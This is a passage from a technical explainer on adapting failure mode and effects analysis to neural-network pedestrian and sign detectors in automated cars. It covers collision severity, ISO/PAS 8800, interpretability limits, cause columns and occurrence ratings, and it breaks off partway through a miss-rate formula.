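| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

An FMEA might describe all five lines as "misses the vehicle ahead", although they range from no crash to the highest severity class, a difference of only 1.6 seconds. The classes apply to people wearing seat belts in the front of the moving car. They would be misleading for a pedestrian, because a car could badly injure a pedestrian at 5.3 metres per second (19 km/h).

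The engineers next ask which inputs would make each component produce the dangerous output. The planning software stops braking if the tracking software reports nothing ahead, which happens after enough missed detections. If the exact condition is too complicated, the engineers replace it with a simpler one that covers every dangerous sequence and some harmless ones. In the example, they count all missed images, including those the tracking software would bridge. At ten images a second, a crash then requires at least 19 misses during the approach, and an S3 crash at least 36. The backward reasoning stops at the network, because nobody can calculate which images will cause a miss.

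MoSAFE was tested on real driving software in a simulator, with the gap in detection timed to do the most harm. The model predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed images would be safe. In the simulator, 23 missed images caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused a collision in 17% of runs, and 27 caused one in every run. The predicted limit was lower than the simulated one mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could during the gap.

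Some large errors are harmless. If the car in the 54 km/h example always braked half as hard as it needed to, it would keep recalculating and brake harder as it got closer. It would overshoot its stopping point by less than 2 metres, which is acceptable if it was meant to stop 5 metres short.

Popov and colleagues assumed that each overlooked hazard had a fixed probability of leading to an accident, however long the car overlooked it. As a result, the accident rate in their model was almost the same whether the car overlooked a hazard for 0.8 seconds on average or 3.2. Their result therefore doesn't justify leaving duration out of an FMEA, even though it appears to show that duration doesn't matter.

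MoSAFE requires a fairly complete design, including the driving rules, the tracking logic, the reaction delays and the car's dynamics, which a team at the concept stage would not have. The method also requires conventional software between the network and the brakes. It does not work for a car that consists mainly of neural networks, because the signals between them have no meaning that an engineer can read and specify.

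### The missed pedestrian in three scenes

In the running example, the car is driving at 50 km/h and its detector should report a person 60 metres ahead. Suppose the detector misses the person for two seconds and then reports them correctly. By then the car is 32 metres from them. The fixed margin and processing time in the earlier braking formula leave about 21 metres for braking. The car needs 14 metres on a dry road with a grip of 0.7, but 33 metres with the cautious value of 0.3.

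| Scene | Effect on planning | Effect on the car and the person | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is walking across and leaves the car's lane within the two seconds | No plan to brake, and none needed | The car passes without contact | 1 |
| The person has stopped in the car's lane, and the road is dry | No plan to brake for two seconds, then emergency braking | The car stops in time, but a vehicle behind may hit it | 5 |
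| The person has stopped in the car's lane, and the road is slippery | No plan to brake for two seconds, then emergency braking | The car hits the person at about 30 km/h | 10 |

The 5 is a judgement, because it depends on the traffic behind the car. If the miss lasted one second, the shortest duration this row covers, the car would have about 34 metres to brake and could just stop even on the slippery road.

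The team can keep a single failure mode and give each scene its own line with its own severity. The line rated 10 should determine how urgently the team acts, but its occurrence rating has to count only misses of two seconds or more when someone is standing in the lane on a slippery road. Using the rate of all missed pedestrians would combine the worst effect with the frequency of mostly harmless errors. The team should also review the lines whenever engineers change the tracking, planning or braking, even if the detector stays the same.

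## How far down can the analysis go when the network cannot be divided?

An FMEA can link a missed pedestrian to the brakes, but it has no smaller functions inside the detector to link the miss to. Dividing a network into functions is much harder than dividing the system around it, which is ordinary engineering.

### Dividing the system around the network

Molloy and McDermid broke an automated lane-keeping system down into five levels before they applied their guidewords. One branch covers objects ahead of the car:

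| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A complete feature that the driver can use | Lane keeping, including automatic emergency braking |
| Capability | Something the vehicle must be able to do to provide the service | Track objects ahead |
| Function | The data processing that the capability needs | Locate objects |
| Implementation | The hardware and software that carry out the function | Detection from camera images |
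| Data source | The unit that supplies the data | Forward-looking camera |

A service can contain other services. Lane keeping, for example, includes adaptive cruise control, lane centring and emergency braking. A function can also have several implementations. Radar, lidar and the camera can each locate objects, and each has its own branch.

Nothing in the top three levels depends on machine learning. A team that replaced the network with hand-written software could keep the same functions and most of the same failure modes.

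The breakdown stops at "detection from camera images", a single box that contains everything the network learned and has only the camera below it. Molloy and McDermid worked higher up, between capabilities and functions, so that their results would not depend on a particular sensor or algorithm. The limit is visible in their tables for camera-based lane centring, where "incorrect interpretation of camera data" is among the possible causes of all 26 deviations. That entry is correct whenever the network is at fault, but it can't help an engineer decide what to change.

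Elsewhere they go a little further and distinguish an object that the system never detects from one that it detects, fails to classify and then rejects. If the detector and the classifier are separate programs, an engineer can tell these failures apart by looking at what the detector passes to the classifier. If one network does both jobs and outputs only the finished list, both failures look like a missing entry.

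Functions that are separate in the concept can be merged in the design. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes road-sign detection as three conceptual functions: prepare the image, draw boxes around objects, and classify what is in each box. The example then uses a YOLO ("you only look once") model, a type of network that produces boxes and classes together. Only image preparation remains separate, so it can have its own FMEA rows, such as one for failing to reject an image that is too dark to use. A team can still list wrong boxes and wrong classes as failure modes, but it cannot check the boxes before classification begins.

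The requirements merge too. Hawkins starts with three for stop signs: the network must detect them in 95% of images taken within 80 metres, rarely report one that isn't there, and place each within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins then combines all three into one requirement for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A network could keep that score while missing more signs and reporting fewer false detections, which an FMEA would treat as changes in two separate rows. Hawkins recognises this difficulty and expects the team to justify that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements.

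### When one network drives the whole car

ISO 26262 describes software as a hierarchy of components, with units at the bottom, so an assessor can understand a complicated system piece by piece. Salay and colleagues asked in 2017 what would happen if one network replaced the hierarchy. They cite a 2016 experiment in which Bojarski and colleagues trained a network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands, with no separate lane detection or path planning.

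They argue that the software unit "no longer exists" in such an end-to-end system, because a unit is something engineers can develop independently of the overall architecture. The network's layers are not units, because the same layers could learn many different jobs. They are closer to a general-purpose machine on which the learned function runs. Any structure that researchers find in the network afterwards is not a unit either, because it is a by-product of training and could change arbitrarily if engineers retrained the network on slightly different data.

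The claim about retraining depends on training being able to end at many different sets of parameter values. Even two networks trained on the same data can therefore behave alike but be quite different inside. An engineer who has analysed the parts of one network cannot assume that the analysis applies to the other.

Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside components, with conventional software connecting them. They also warned that in some cases an end-to-end system needs exponentially more training data. End-to-end systems are nevertheless used on the road. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its supervised driving software, from early 2024, describe a single end-to-end network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips. ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to particular AI methods, so it does not exclude such systems.

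When the network cannot be divided, the lowest row of the FMEA moves up. "Detect pedestrians" has no output of its own in an end-to-end car, so the team has nothing to compare with the real scene. The first output it can check is the car's steering and speed. "Does not slow for a person crossing", which was an effect in the running example, becomes the failure mode. The team can still rate its severity and test for it, but can't tell whether the network failed to detect the person or detected them and drove badly anyway. These two faults would probably need different training data to correct.

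Some designs produce readable intermediate outputs. UniAD, a research system from 2023, is one network trained as a whole, but it has stages for tracking, mapping, motion prediction and planning, and people can inspect each stage's output. These outputs may not restore the missing row, because the stages pass learned internal values to each other, and the readable list of objects is decoded from those values. The planning stage might respond to a person who is missing from the list, or not respond to one who is on it.

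| Design | Lowest function with an output to check | Failure mode for the person crossing at night |
|---|---|---|
| Separate detector and planner | Detect pedestrians | No entry in the list for one second |
| One network with readable stages | Detect pedestrians | No entry in the list for one second, but the effect on the plan is uncertain |
| One network from image to controls | Drive the car | The car does not slow down |

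In the middle design, engineers could measure the uncertain effect by changing the internal values that represent a person and checking whether the car still brakes. If the planner receives only the list, as in the first design, engineers don't need this test, because the planner has no other information about the person. For FMEA, a narrow connection between two networks is more useful than a readable display.

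### Networks designed to be readable

Attempts to look inside neural networks are older than deep learning. Salay and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1990s tried to make networks easier to assess by extracting more understandable descriptions from them after training. In the 2000s, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly at the University of York instead restricted the network from the start. They used a hybrid design whose behaviour engineers could write out as fuzzy rules, such as "if the temperature is high and the pressure is low, reduce the fuel". Engineers could analyse each rule for hazards and limit how far training could change it.

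Such a rule can serve as a small function in a worksheet because it has a stated output, and an analyst can ask what happens if it gives too much, too little or nothing. In a 2007 paper, Kurd, Kelly and Jim Austin developed the approach into criteria for using neural networks in a safety case. Salay and colleagues also cite the paper for its catalogue of network faults and failure modes.

The approach suits functions with a few measured inputs. A camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels or more, and no single pixel means anything like "high temperature". Rules about pixels would be unreadable, and rules about legs or coats would first need something to recognise them, which is the original problem. Kurd and Kelly showed that engineers can design a learned function to be divisible, but their method does not extend easily to "detect pedestrians".

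### Looking for functions in a trained network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start with an ordinary trained network and try to work out how it computes its outputs. If they found parts with clear jobs, an FMEA could go down another level. Suppose that one part of the pedestrian detector is active whenever there are legs in the image. The team could write a row for it:

| Column | Entry |
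|---|---|
| Function | Respond to legs |
| Failure mode | No response to legs under a long coat |
| Effect on the detector | No entry for the person |

Results so far are discouraging for anyone who wants a complete set of such rows. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes the Alignment Research Center's attempts to understand very small networks that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 adjustable values. They put substantial effort into another with 432, far fewer than the millions in a typical pedestrian detector, and did not succeed.

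Full understanding is a demanding standard, and larger groups have tried for something less exact on much bigger models. Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to break a network into understandable components and describe how they interact, which is almost exactly what an FMEA would need. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult and that the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither decision proves that the aim is impossible, and Lindsey also cites more urgent work, including investigations of models that have misbehaved. But FMEA teams should not plan on having a list of a network's components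 soon.

The most optimistic view is in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. It argues that most individual neurons already have understandable functions and that earlier studies made networks look more tangled than they are. One example is InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. In a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

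Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how many of a neuron's weak responses an analyst counts. Weak responses matter for safety because a neuron that responds strongly to legs might respond weakly to fence posts, and in an unusual scene the weak response might decide the output. An analyst who knew what each neuron does would also still need to know how thousands of them combine to produce or omit an entry in the list.

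Cammarata's results also bear on the claim about retraining, which Salay and colleagues supported by reasoning about training, without running an experiment. Cammarata trained versions of the image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In a small version, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds. If that holds generally, "arbitrarily" is too strong, because the structure changes in a way that makes sense. But it still changes, so a row for "respond to cars" in one version would have to become several rows in the next, and someone would have to find the right neurons again.

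This problem is common in engineering practice. In the road-sign example, Hawkins describes training many candidate networks and choosing one by its performance on test images. FMEA rows about the internals of one candidate would be useless if the team chose another. Hawkins starts from a network that had already learned to perceive the road for an automated truck, which may preserve more of the internal structure than training from scratch, but this would need to be checked.

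An explanation can also look convincing and be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks, whose values are random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. An engineer who finds a "leg detector" should therefore run the same method on an untrained network of the same design. If the method finds a leg detector there too, the original finding is weak evidence about the trained network. The paper also recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

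An FMEA requires a statement of what a function is supposed to do, but even a correct interpretability study shows only what a part of the network usually responds to. Better tools would not close this gap, because nobody required the leg detector to respond to legs under a coat, or even to exist. The team could decide that it should respond to covered legs, but they would be inventing a requirement for something no one designed. The network as a whole might also meet its requirement without the leg detector, since other parts may find the same person by their head and shoulders.

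The findings are still useful as suggestions for what to test. If part of the detector seems to respond to legs, the team has a good reason to collect night images of people in long coats and count how many the whole detector misses. That test has a clear pass or fail, and its result is valid even if the explanation was wrong.

### When two rows share one network

Worksheets list "detect pedestrians" and "estimate lane geometry" as separate functions, but one network often performs both. Shared layers turn the camera image into internal values. Two smaller sets of layers, usually called heads, both use these values, one to list the pedestrians and the other to estimate the lane. Designers like this arrangement because the car does most of the calculation only once.

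Poor values from the body can spoil both outputs in the same image. A tree-shaped breakdown tends to hide this. Molloy and McDermid's diagram repeats the forward-looking camera under each function that uses it, as if there were many cameras. They acknowledge that such interconnected systems may be prone to many common mode failures, in which one cause affects several functions, but leave these outside their analysis.

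Two failure modes that look mild in separate rows of the FMEA can be lethal when they occur together. For example, a car might be travelling at 72 km/h in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane on an unlit road while a person walks half a metre outside the lane.

| What fails | What happens | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian output misses the person | The car stays in its lane and passes them | 1 |
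| The lane curvature is wrong by 0.001 per metre, towards the person's side | The planner sees the person and brakes as the car drifts | 5 |
| Both, in the same images | The car drifts out of its lane and hits the person after about two and a half seconds | 10 |

The severities are judgements, and the drift comes from the lane formula used earlier. After 51 metres the car is 1.3 metres off course, half a metre beyond its 0.8-metre margin.

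As with the sign reader's two outputs, a shared cause makes the failures coincide more often than they would by chance. Suppose each output failed in one of every 1,000 such encounters, and one in ten of the missed pedestrians resulted from poor values in the shared body that also spoiled the lane estimate. Both outputs would then fail together once in 10,000 encounters, instead of once in a million if the failures were independent. A team that analysed the rows one at a time would miss the third line of the table.

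The team can address this without understanding the shared layers by adding a row for "pedestrian and lane outputs wrong together" and testing it with images that carry both kinds of label. It can also use fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break connections or randomly change values and observe the result. Salay and colleagues note that this works on neural networks as it does on ordinary software. If damage to the shared layers regularly makes both outputs wrong, the rows are linked. Because injected damage differs from a weakness the network learned, the test shows that the outputs can fail together, but not how often they will.

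Sharing also weakens some safeguards. A second pedestrian recogniser is a poor check on the first if both use the same body, because they may miss the same people. If engineers retrain the body to find more pedestrians at night, the lane output may change too, so they would need to retest both outputs.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires inside the network

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety analysis of an AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements. The aim is to determine whether the system can meet its safety requirements. The practicability condition applies only to the elements, so a team must always analyse the outputs.

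This requirement is much weaker than that of ISO 26262, which expects engineers to apply specified techniques to every software unit. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the 34 techniques for units did not apply to learned components at all. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a team can satisfy the requirement with no analysis below the output of "detect pedestrians" if it can defend the claim that going further was impracticable. That claim is easy to defend at present for the inside of a large detector.

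The exception is harder to defend for image preparation, the step that removes duplicate detections, and the tracking software. These belong to the architecture around the network, and people wrote most of them. A team that skipped them because "the AI is a black box" would be misusing the exception. The shared body is a less obvious case. Nobody can say what each of its values means, but a team can see from the design which outputs depend on it.

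The standard leaves open the possibility of finding units inside networks. Its three-page annex on the subject is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. In an August 2024 draft, ISO also listed "interpretable latent features", internal values that people can understand, among possible safety measures during training.

Making the duty depend on what is practicable has a weakness, because the developer partly decides what is practicable by choosing the design. A company that connects a separate detector to a planner can analyse both, while one that trains a single network from camera to steering can truthfully say that it has no such elements to analyse, and so has less to do. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to justify their choice of AI technology, and an assessor could use that requirement to ask why a design with fewer places to check was necessary.

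## What can be written in the cause column?

After a team divides the sign reader into smaller functions, Campean and colleagues use the failure modes of those functions as causes in the sign reader's top-level rows. A trained network has no such functions, so its causes must come from another source.

A useful cause is something an engineer can test for or change. For the missed pedestrian, "the network does not recognise the person" only repeats the failure mode. The team can look for a cause in the conditions on the road, the process that produced the network, or the camera and computer the network depends on.

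### Conditions on the road

The triggering conditions of ISO 21448 can serve as causes. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The narrow view does harm only when the car drives through a bend with a slower vehicle ahead, which the radar then detects late.

The bend is not a sufficient cause, since a radar with a wider view would cope with it. Nor is the narrow view, which has no effect in other scenes. A cause entry therefore needs both the condition and the weakness. For a person crossing at night, a team might write:

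| Triggering condition | Weakness it may expose |
|---|---|
| A dark coat on an unlit road | The network relies on contrast between people and their background |
| An oncoming car's headlights beside the person | The network loses dim objects next to bright ones |
| A person pushing a bicycle | The training images mostly show people walking with nothing in their hands |
| A person crossing on a skateboard | The training data contain only people moving at walking pace |

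According to *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, the skateboarder example comes from ISO 21448. In the standard's version, the detection software ignores the person because they are moving too fast.

The weaknesses in the right column are guesses until someone tests them, unlike the conditions in the left column, which anyone can observe. If the detector misses people in dark coats but finds people in pale coats at the same distance on the same road, low contrast is a plausible explanation. If it misses both, the team should look for another explanation.

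Engineers can usually remove a cause by redesigning a part, but not when the cause is a condition such as night. They can instead test whether the function performs acceptably in that condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) does this for a learned lidar detector, testing it against a target for wrongly accepted detections, one triggering condition at a time. For each condition, the data may show that the detector meets the target, show that it does not, or be insufficient to decide.

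If the detector fails the test in a condition, its supplier can choose a different threshold for accepting detections in that condition, provided the car can detect when the condition applies. A single threshold for several conditions removes that requirement, but it has to pass the test in each of them. The carmaker can also exclude the condition from the operational design domain, limit what the car does in it, or add a safeguard in the tracking, sensor fusion or planning software. A stricter threshold may also reject real objects, so the detector has to meet a second target for missed objects, which engineers can test in the same way.

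Triggering conditions describe when a network fails but not how it came to have the weakness. An engineer can't tell from "dark coat on an unlit road" whether the training data had too few such images, or enough of them but with bad labels.

### Is a dark image a bad input?

A team might be tempted to move night, as a cause, from the detector's rows to the camera's, citing the handbook's rule that a wrong input belongs to the preceding function.

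The rule doesn't apply here, because a correct image of an unlit road is dark. The camera has worked correctly, so its rows contain no failure that could explain the miss. Moving the cause there would remove it from the worksheet. Campean and colleagues recommend supplementing the rule with noise factors (outside influences on a function's input) and testing the system's robustness against them. Darkness is a noise factor, so it should stay in the detector's row.

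Other cases are harder to place:

| What happens | Image the detector receives | Where the cause belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A person in a dark coat crosses an unlit road | Dark but faithful | Detector |
| A fault makes the camera's exposure too short | Darker than the camera should deliver | Camera |
| Bright lights cause flare in an undamaged lens | Bright spots over the person | Depends on the camera's specification |
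| The person is too dark to separate from the road by any method | Faithful, but with nothing to find | Choice of sensor or headlights |

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists flare as a camera failure, although it traces flare to reflections within the normal structure of the lens. An analyst following ISO 21448 could equally treat the bright light as a triggering condition. Which cause to record depends on whether the camera was required to deliver a usable image with such a light in view.

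To apply the rule consistently, the team needs a measurable requirement for the image. It could specify the minimum contrast between the road and a person in dark clothing 60 metres away, lit only by the car's headlights. If the image meets the requirement and the detector still misses the person, the cause belongs in the detector's row. If nobody wrote such a requirement, the team has found an insufficiency of specification, which also goes in the worksheet.

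### Defects in how engineers made the network

A network's weakness on unlit roads may result from a mistake in data collection, labelling or training. *Introducing the ML FMEA*, by engineers from Torc and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, describes a way to search for such mistakes. It divides development into 11 steps, from requesting data through training and deployment to analysing feedback from the field. For each step, a template lists possible failure modes, their causes and practices that may prevent them. The team doing the analysis adds the effects and ratings.

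One row of the template covers preprocessing, in which engineers clean the data before training. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of this for the night pedestrian.

| Column | Entry in the template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data | Clean the labelled road images |
| Guideword | Missing | Some images have no exposure reading |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing | The script deletes every image without a reading |
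| Cause | Poor handling of missing values | Nobody checked which images lack readings, and most are from the night |
| Best practice or control | Standardize data cleaning procedures | Count the day and night images that each step removes |
| Effect | For the team to fill in | More missed pedestrians on unlit roads? |

Suppose the team starts with 90,000 day images and 10,000 night images, and the reading is missing from 2% of the day images and 40% of the night images. The script deletes 5,800 images, which might not worry anyone because it is less than 6% of the total. But 4,000 of them are night images, so the network trains on 6,000 night images instead of 10,000.

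The last line has a question mark because nobody can work out from the defect alone how it will affect the network. This is the method's main limitation. With fewer night images, the network might miss more people, detect more people who aren't there, or perform much as before if the remaining images are varied enough. To find out, the team could train several networks with the deleted images and several without them, then compare their misses on the same night roads. The team needs several of each because two training runs can differ by chance.

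A camera team would also need to adapt the template before using it. Its failure-mode column refers by name to the machine learning model, but the entry "insufficient data preprocessing" is a failure of a development step. Some of the controls are also weak. For poorly chosen input features, the template recommends documenting every data transformation, which helps engineers trace a mistake but doesn't prevent one.

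A process FMEA of this kind works best alongside a functional one. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), Paul Schmitt explained that the ML FMEA takes severity ratings from the system-level FMEA and supplies occurrence ratings to it. The functional FMEA records that missing a pedestrian could be lethal, and the ML FMEA lists the development steps that might have contributed. The panel warned that the ML FMEA does not replace a hazard analysis.

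Examining the process can also correct a hasty diagnosis. Krzysztof Pennar, a safety engineer at Torc, had seen analyses under ISO 21448 that simply recommended better training data. He pointed out that the data may be adequate but the people labelling them may have made the same error throughout. If they overlooked pedestrians in dark images, collecting more night images and labelling them the same way would make the problem worse.

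Schmitt described the original method as conceptual and said Torc had spent several months trying it on a real model. In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) report on its use for automated vehicles and humanoid robots. They added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before examining the pipeline. They also added a step for constructing the ground truth (the correct answers used in training), or the reward signals for systems that learn by trial and error. The usual FMEA rating criteria had proved ambiguous for machine learning development, so they wrote new ones. They also matched the method's documents to the requirements of five standards and technical reports, including ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

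One of the new steps covers labelling, which had no step of its own among the original 11 even though Pennar's pedestrian example depends on it. The other, Step Zero, lets a team start with the danger to someone crossing at night and search the pipeline for possible causes. The team still needs an experiment to show whether the deleted images lead to missed pedestrians.

Some missed detections are not caused by a defect. *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Hu) explains that a network can be wrong even on the images it was trained on, because training reduces the average error over all of them. A team could follow every recommended practice and still have a detector that misses some people in dark coats.

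### Faults in the camera and the computer

Cameras and computers have parts that people designed, so a conventional FMEA works for them. Ceccarelli and Secci applied one to a camera's lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor. They recorded whether each failure would leave the car with an altered image or no image. They could not give credible risk ratings, because they had no reference data.

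They then simulated 130 versions of the failures on street images from KITTI and ran six trained object detectors on the altered images. The table gives the loss in average precision for detecting cars for the four detectors that use a single camera. These detectors scored between 86% and 89% on clean images.

| Simulated failure | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 dead pixels | At most 4 |
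| Dirt on the lens, worst pattern | 9 to 12 |
| Flare | 27 to 32 |
| Raindrops on the lens, worst pattern | 48 to 67 |
| Colour filter not working | More than 75 |

An engineer could hardly have predicted these effects from the pictures. Most people can recognise a car in a black-and-white photograph, yet losing the colour nearly disabled all four detectors. This may be partly because none of them had been trained on images with altered colours. A fifth detector, which uses two cameras, had no such training either, but it lost only 3 points when one camera lost its colour, probably partly because the other camera was still working.

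The figures are for cars in daylight, so a team can't copy them directly into a row about pedestrians at night. A detection also counted only if its box overlapped the real one by at least 70%, so a blurred or distorted image could lower the score by shifting the boxes, even if the detector missed no cars. To fill in the row, the team would have to repeat the experiment with its own detector and count the missed people.

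Ceccarelli and Secci also tested a simulated car that steers by a single camera. In 150 runs with clean images, it had four collisions. With one dead pixel it had five, a difference that could easily be chance. With completely black images, the car still finished some runs on straight roads because nothing was in its way. A successful drive is therefore weak evidence that a camera fault is harmless.

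Computing faults have received less attention. Hu, at General Motors, noted in 2020 that there was no comprehensive design FMEA for perception software and that nearly all related studies concerned the errors of the network itself. While developing such software, Hu had also met missing data, frozen data and timing faults. Hu simulated them in a standard object detector:

| Fault | Possible causes | Simulation | Likely result for a pedestrian |
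|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Communication error, memory crash | Replace the values in one layer with zeros | Missed |
| Frozen data | Fault in the sensor or its connection | Feed in the previous image again | Reported where they were earlier |
| Slow processing | Memory leak, programs blocking each other | Add a delay between images | Reported late |

After a failure, an engineer can look for traces of these faults, such as a layer full of zeros or two identical consecutive images. If the recordings contain no such trace, the team has reason to suspect the network's training. A frozen camera image belongs in the camera's rows, but a memory crash that erases values inside the network belongs in the detector's cause column, because the detector received a proper image.

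### Checking for missing causes

Four safety specialists at Bosch have compiled a list that a team can use to check its cause column. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, describe 14 "safety concerns", which they define as sources of functional insufficiency in a network. The concerns fall into four groups:

| Group | Concerns | Example for the night pedestrian |
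|---|---|---|
| Open world | Conditions too complex to specify fully; data that do not cover them; changes over time | Few night images show wheelchair users |
| Data | Overlap between training and test data; poor labels; biases; data unlike those the car will meet | The training images came from a different camera |
| Network | Side effects of design choices; unreliable confidence scores; brittleness; incomprehensibility | A slight change in lighting makes the detection disappear |
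| Analysis and evaluation | Among others, differences between what engineers intended, specified and built; test scores that ignore safety | A good average score hides poor results at night |

The list includes causes that someone looking for mistakes could easily overlook. One is the standard way of calculating a classifier's error during training, which gives no extra weight to the most dangerous confusions. Abrecht and colleagues point out that classifying a person as road is worse than classifying a bus as a truck. Standard training does not specifically discourage the first error.

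Some of the concerns are not causes of a miss. If nearly identical images appear in both the training and test data, the test results will look too good, and the team will be more likely to release a network that misses people. In an FMEA, that overlap is a weakness in the controls rather than a cause of the misses. Incomprehensibility is mostly a reason the cause column is hard to fill in.

Abrecht and colleagues assume that the system has no faults, so a team needs to search separately for failures of the camera and computer. They also limit the list to networks that learn from labelled data and process each input without memory of earlier ones. A detector that combines a series of images may have other weaknesses.

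### When several causes act together

Abrecht and colleagues listed concerns instead of wrong outputs because very different triggering conditions can lead to the same wrong output and need different countermeasures. Causes can also combine to produce a single miss. Suppose a detector reports a person only if its confidence is at least 0.5. In good conditions its confidence is 0.9, and an unlit road, a dark coat and a dirty lens each reduce it by 0.25. The detector would still report the person under any one of these conditions, but would miss them under any two. In a real network, the reductions would not simply add up.

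| Conditions present | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Found |
| Any one | 0.65 | Found |
| Any two | 0.40 | Missed |
| All three | 0.15 | Missed |

If the detector misses someone when all three conditions are present, a clean lens, a pale coat or a street lamp alone would not have prevented the miss. An investigator who checks whether the car would have found the person without each condition in turn might therefore wrongly rule out all three. Tests that vary one condition at a time would not have revealed the problem before the car went on sale, because the detector still finds people when only one of the conditions is present.

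The usual FMEA practice of giving each cause its own line also misses failures that occur only when several conditions combine. A team can add lines for combinations, but ten conditions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so it has to choose which ones to include. The best candidates are conditions that tend to occur together, such as unlit roads, dark coats and dirty lenses in winter.

Changing the network can help with several conditions at once. If retraining on more varied night images halved each of the three reductions, the confidence with all three present would be 0.525, just enough for the detector to find the person. Combining sensors can have a similar benefit. But a remedy for one cause can make another failure more frequent. Abrecht and colleagues warn that training a network to resist deliberately misleading images may make it worse on ordinary ones.

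Because several entries may be true of the same miss, the team should record what would show that each one contributes. For the running example, the cause column could contain:

| Possible cause | Evidence that it contributes |
|---|---|
| Dark coat on an unlit road, with a network that relies on contrast | The detector misses fewer people in pale coats on the same road |
| Cleaning script deleted 40% of the night images | Networks trained with those images restored miss fewer people |
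| Annotators overlooked people in dark images | A second check of the labels finds them, and retraining on corrected labels reduces the misses |
| Standard training gave no extra weight to missing a person | Networks trained with a heavier penalty for it miss fewer people |
| Memory fault erased values inside the network | Recordings of the miss show a layer full of zeros |

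## Can occurrence and detection be rated?

After listing the causes, the team has to rate occurrence and detection. The occurrence rating requires a failure rate, which depends on the images the network receives, because a trained network always gives the same answer to the same image. A "5% miss rate" therefore describes the network's performance on a particular set of roads. The team also needs to specify what the percentage counts. A network that misses people in 5% of images might miss everyone briefly or miss one person in twenty the whole time, and the second is far more dangerous.

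### From missed signs to camera frames

Hawkins shows how a limit for the road can become a limit for single images, in the stop-sign example that the British standards body BSI published in January 2025. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The vehicle's safety analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. Engineers compare this with the number of signs the car should meet in that distance, which gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign.
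3. The car sees each sign in many frames (single camera images), so the system architect decides how many frames must contain a detection before the car responds.
4. The car's top speed and its braking distance on a bad road determine how far away the sign must be when that happens.

Hawkins leaves the permitted number of missed signs open and does not calculate the later figures from it. The result is the three requirements that Hawkins later combines into one score:

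| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Missed signs | Detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres |
| False signs | Where there is no stop sign, "not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" |
| Position | Detect stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |

The first requirement limits missed frames, but the safety analysis limited missed signs. Suppose the analysis allows the car to miss one sign per 1,000 miles, and the car passes 500 signs in that distance. A network could detect 475 of them in every frame and the other 25 in none. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the network meets the 95% requirement but misses 25 times as many signs as the analysis allows.

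The wording of the second requirement is ambiguous. Hawkins probably means that the network must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of such frames. Read literally, the requirement forbids only a false-detection rate above 99%, so a network that falsely detected a sign in 90% of them would pass. An engineer used to confidence scores could also read it as a ban on false detections with a score above 99%, which would allow any number with a score of 98%. Even the first reading is lenient, because at 20 frames a second, a 1% rate allows a false stop sign every five seconds on average.

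The third requirement, on position, has no percentage, so strictly it applies to every detection. It overlaps with the first requirement, which already includes correct location. A sign placed 2 metres from its true position would violate the third requirement and count as a missed frame under the first.

### Ten frames are not ten separate chances

Suppose a network misses a sign or a person in 5% of frames, and the car has ten frames in which to detect one. If the misses were independent, the chance of a miss in all ten frames would be 0.05^10, or about one in 10 trillion, which is lower than any occurrence scale goes.

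Now suppose that 1% of encounters are of a kind the network always misses, such as a person in a dark coat on an unlit road, and that misses in the other encounters are independent. Let *q* be the share of encounters that the network always misses, *r* the miss rate per frame in the rest, and *n* the number of frames. Then:

average miss rate per frame = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

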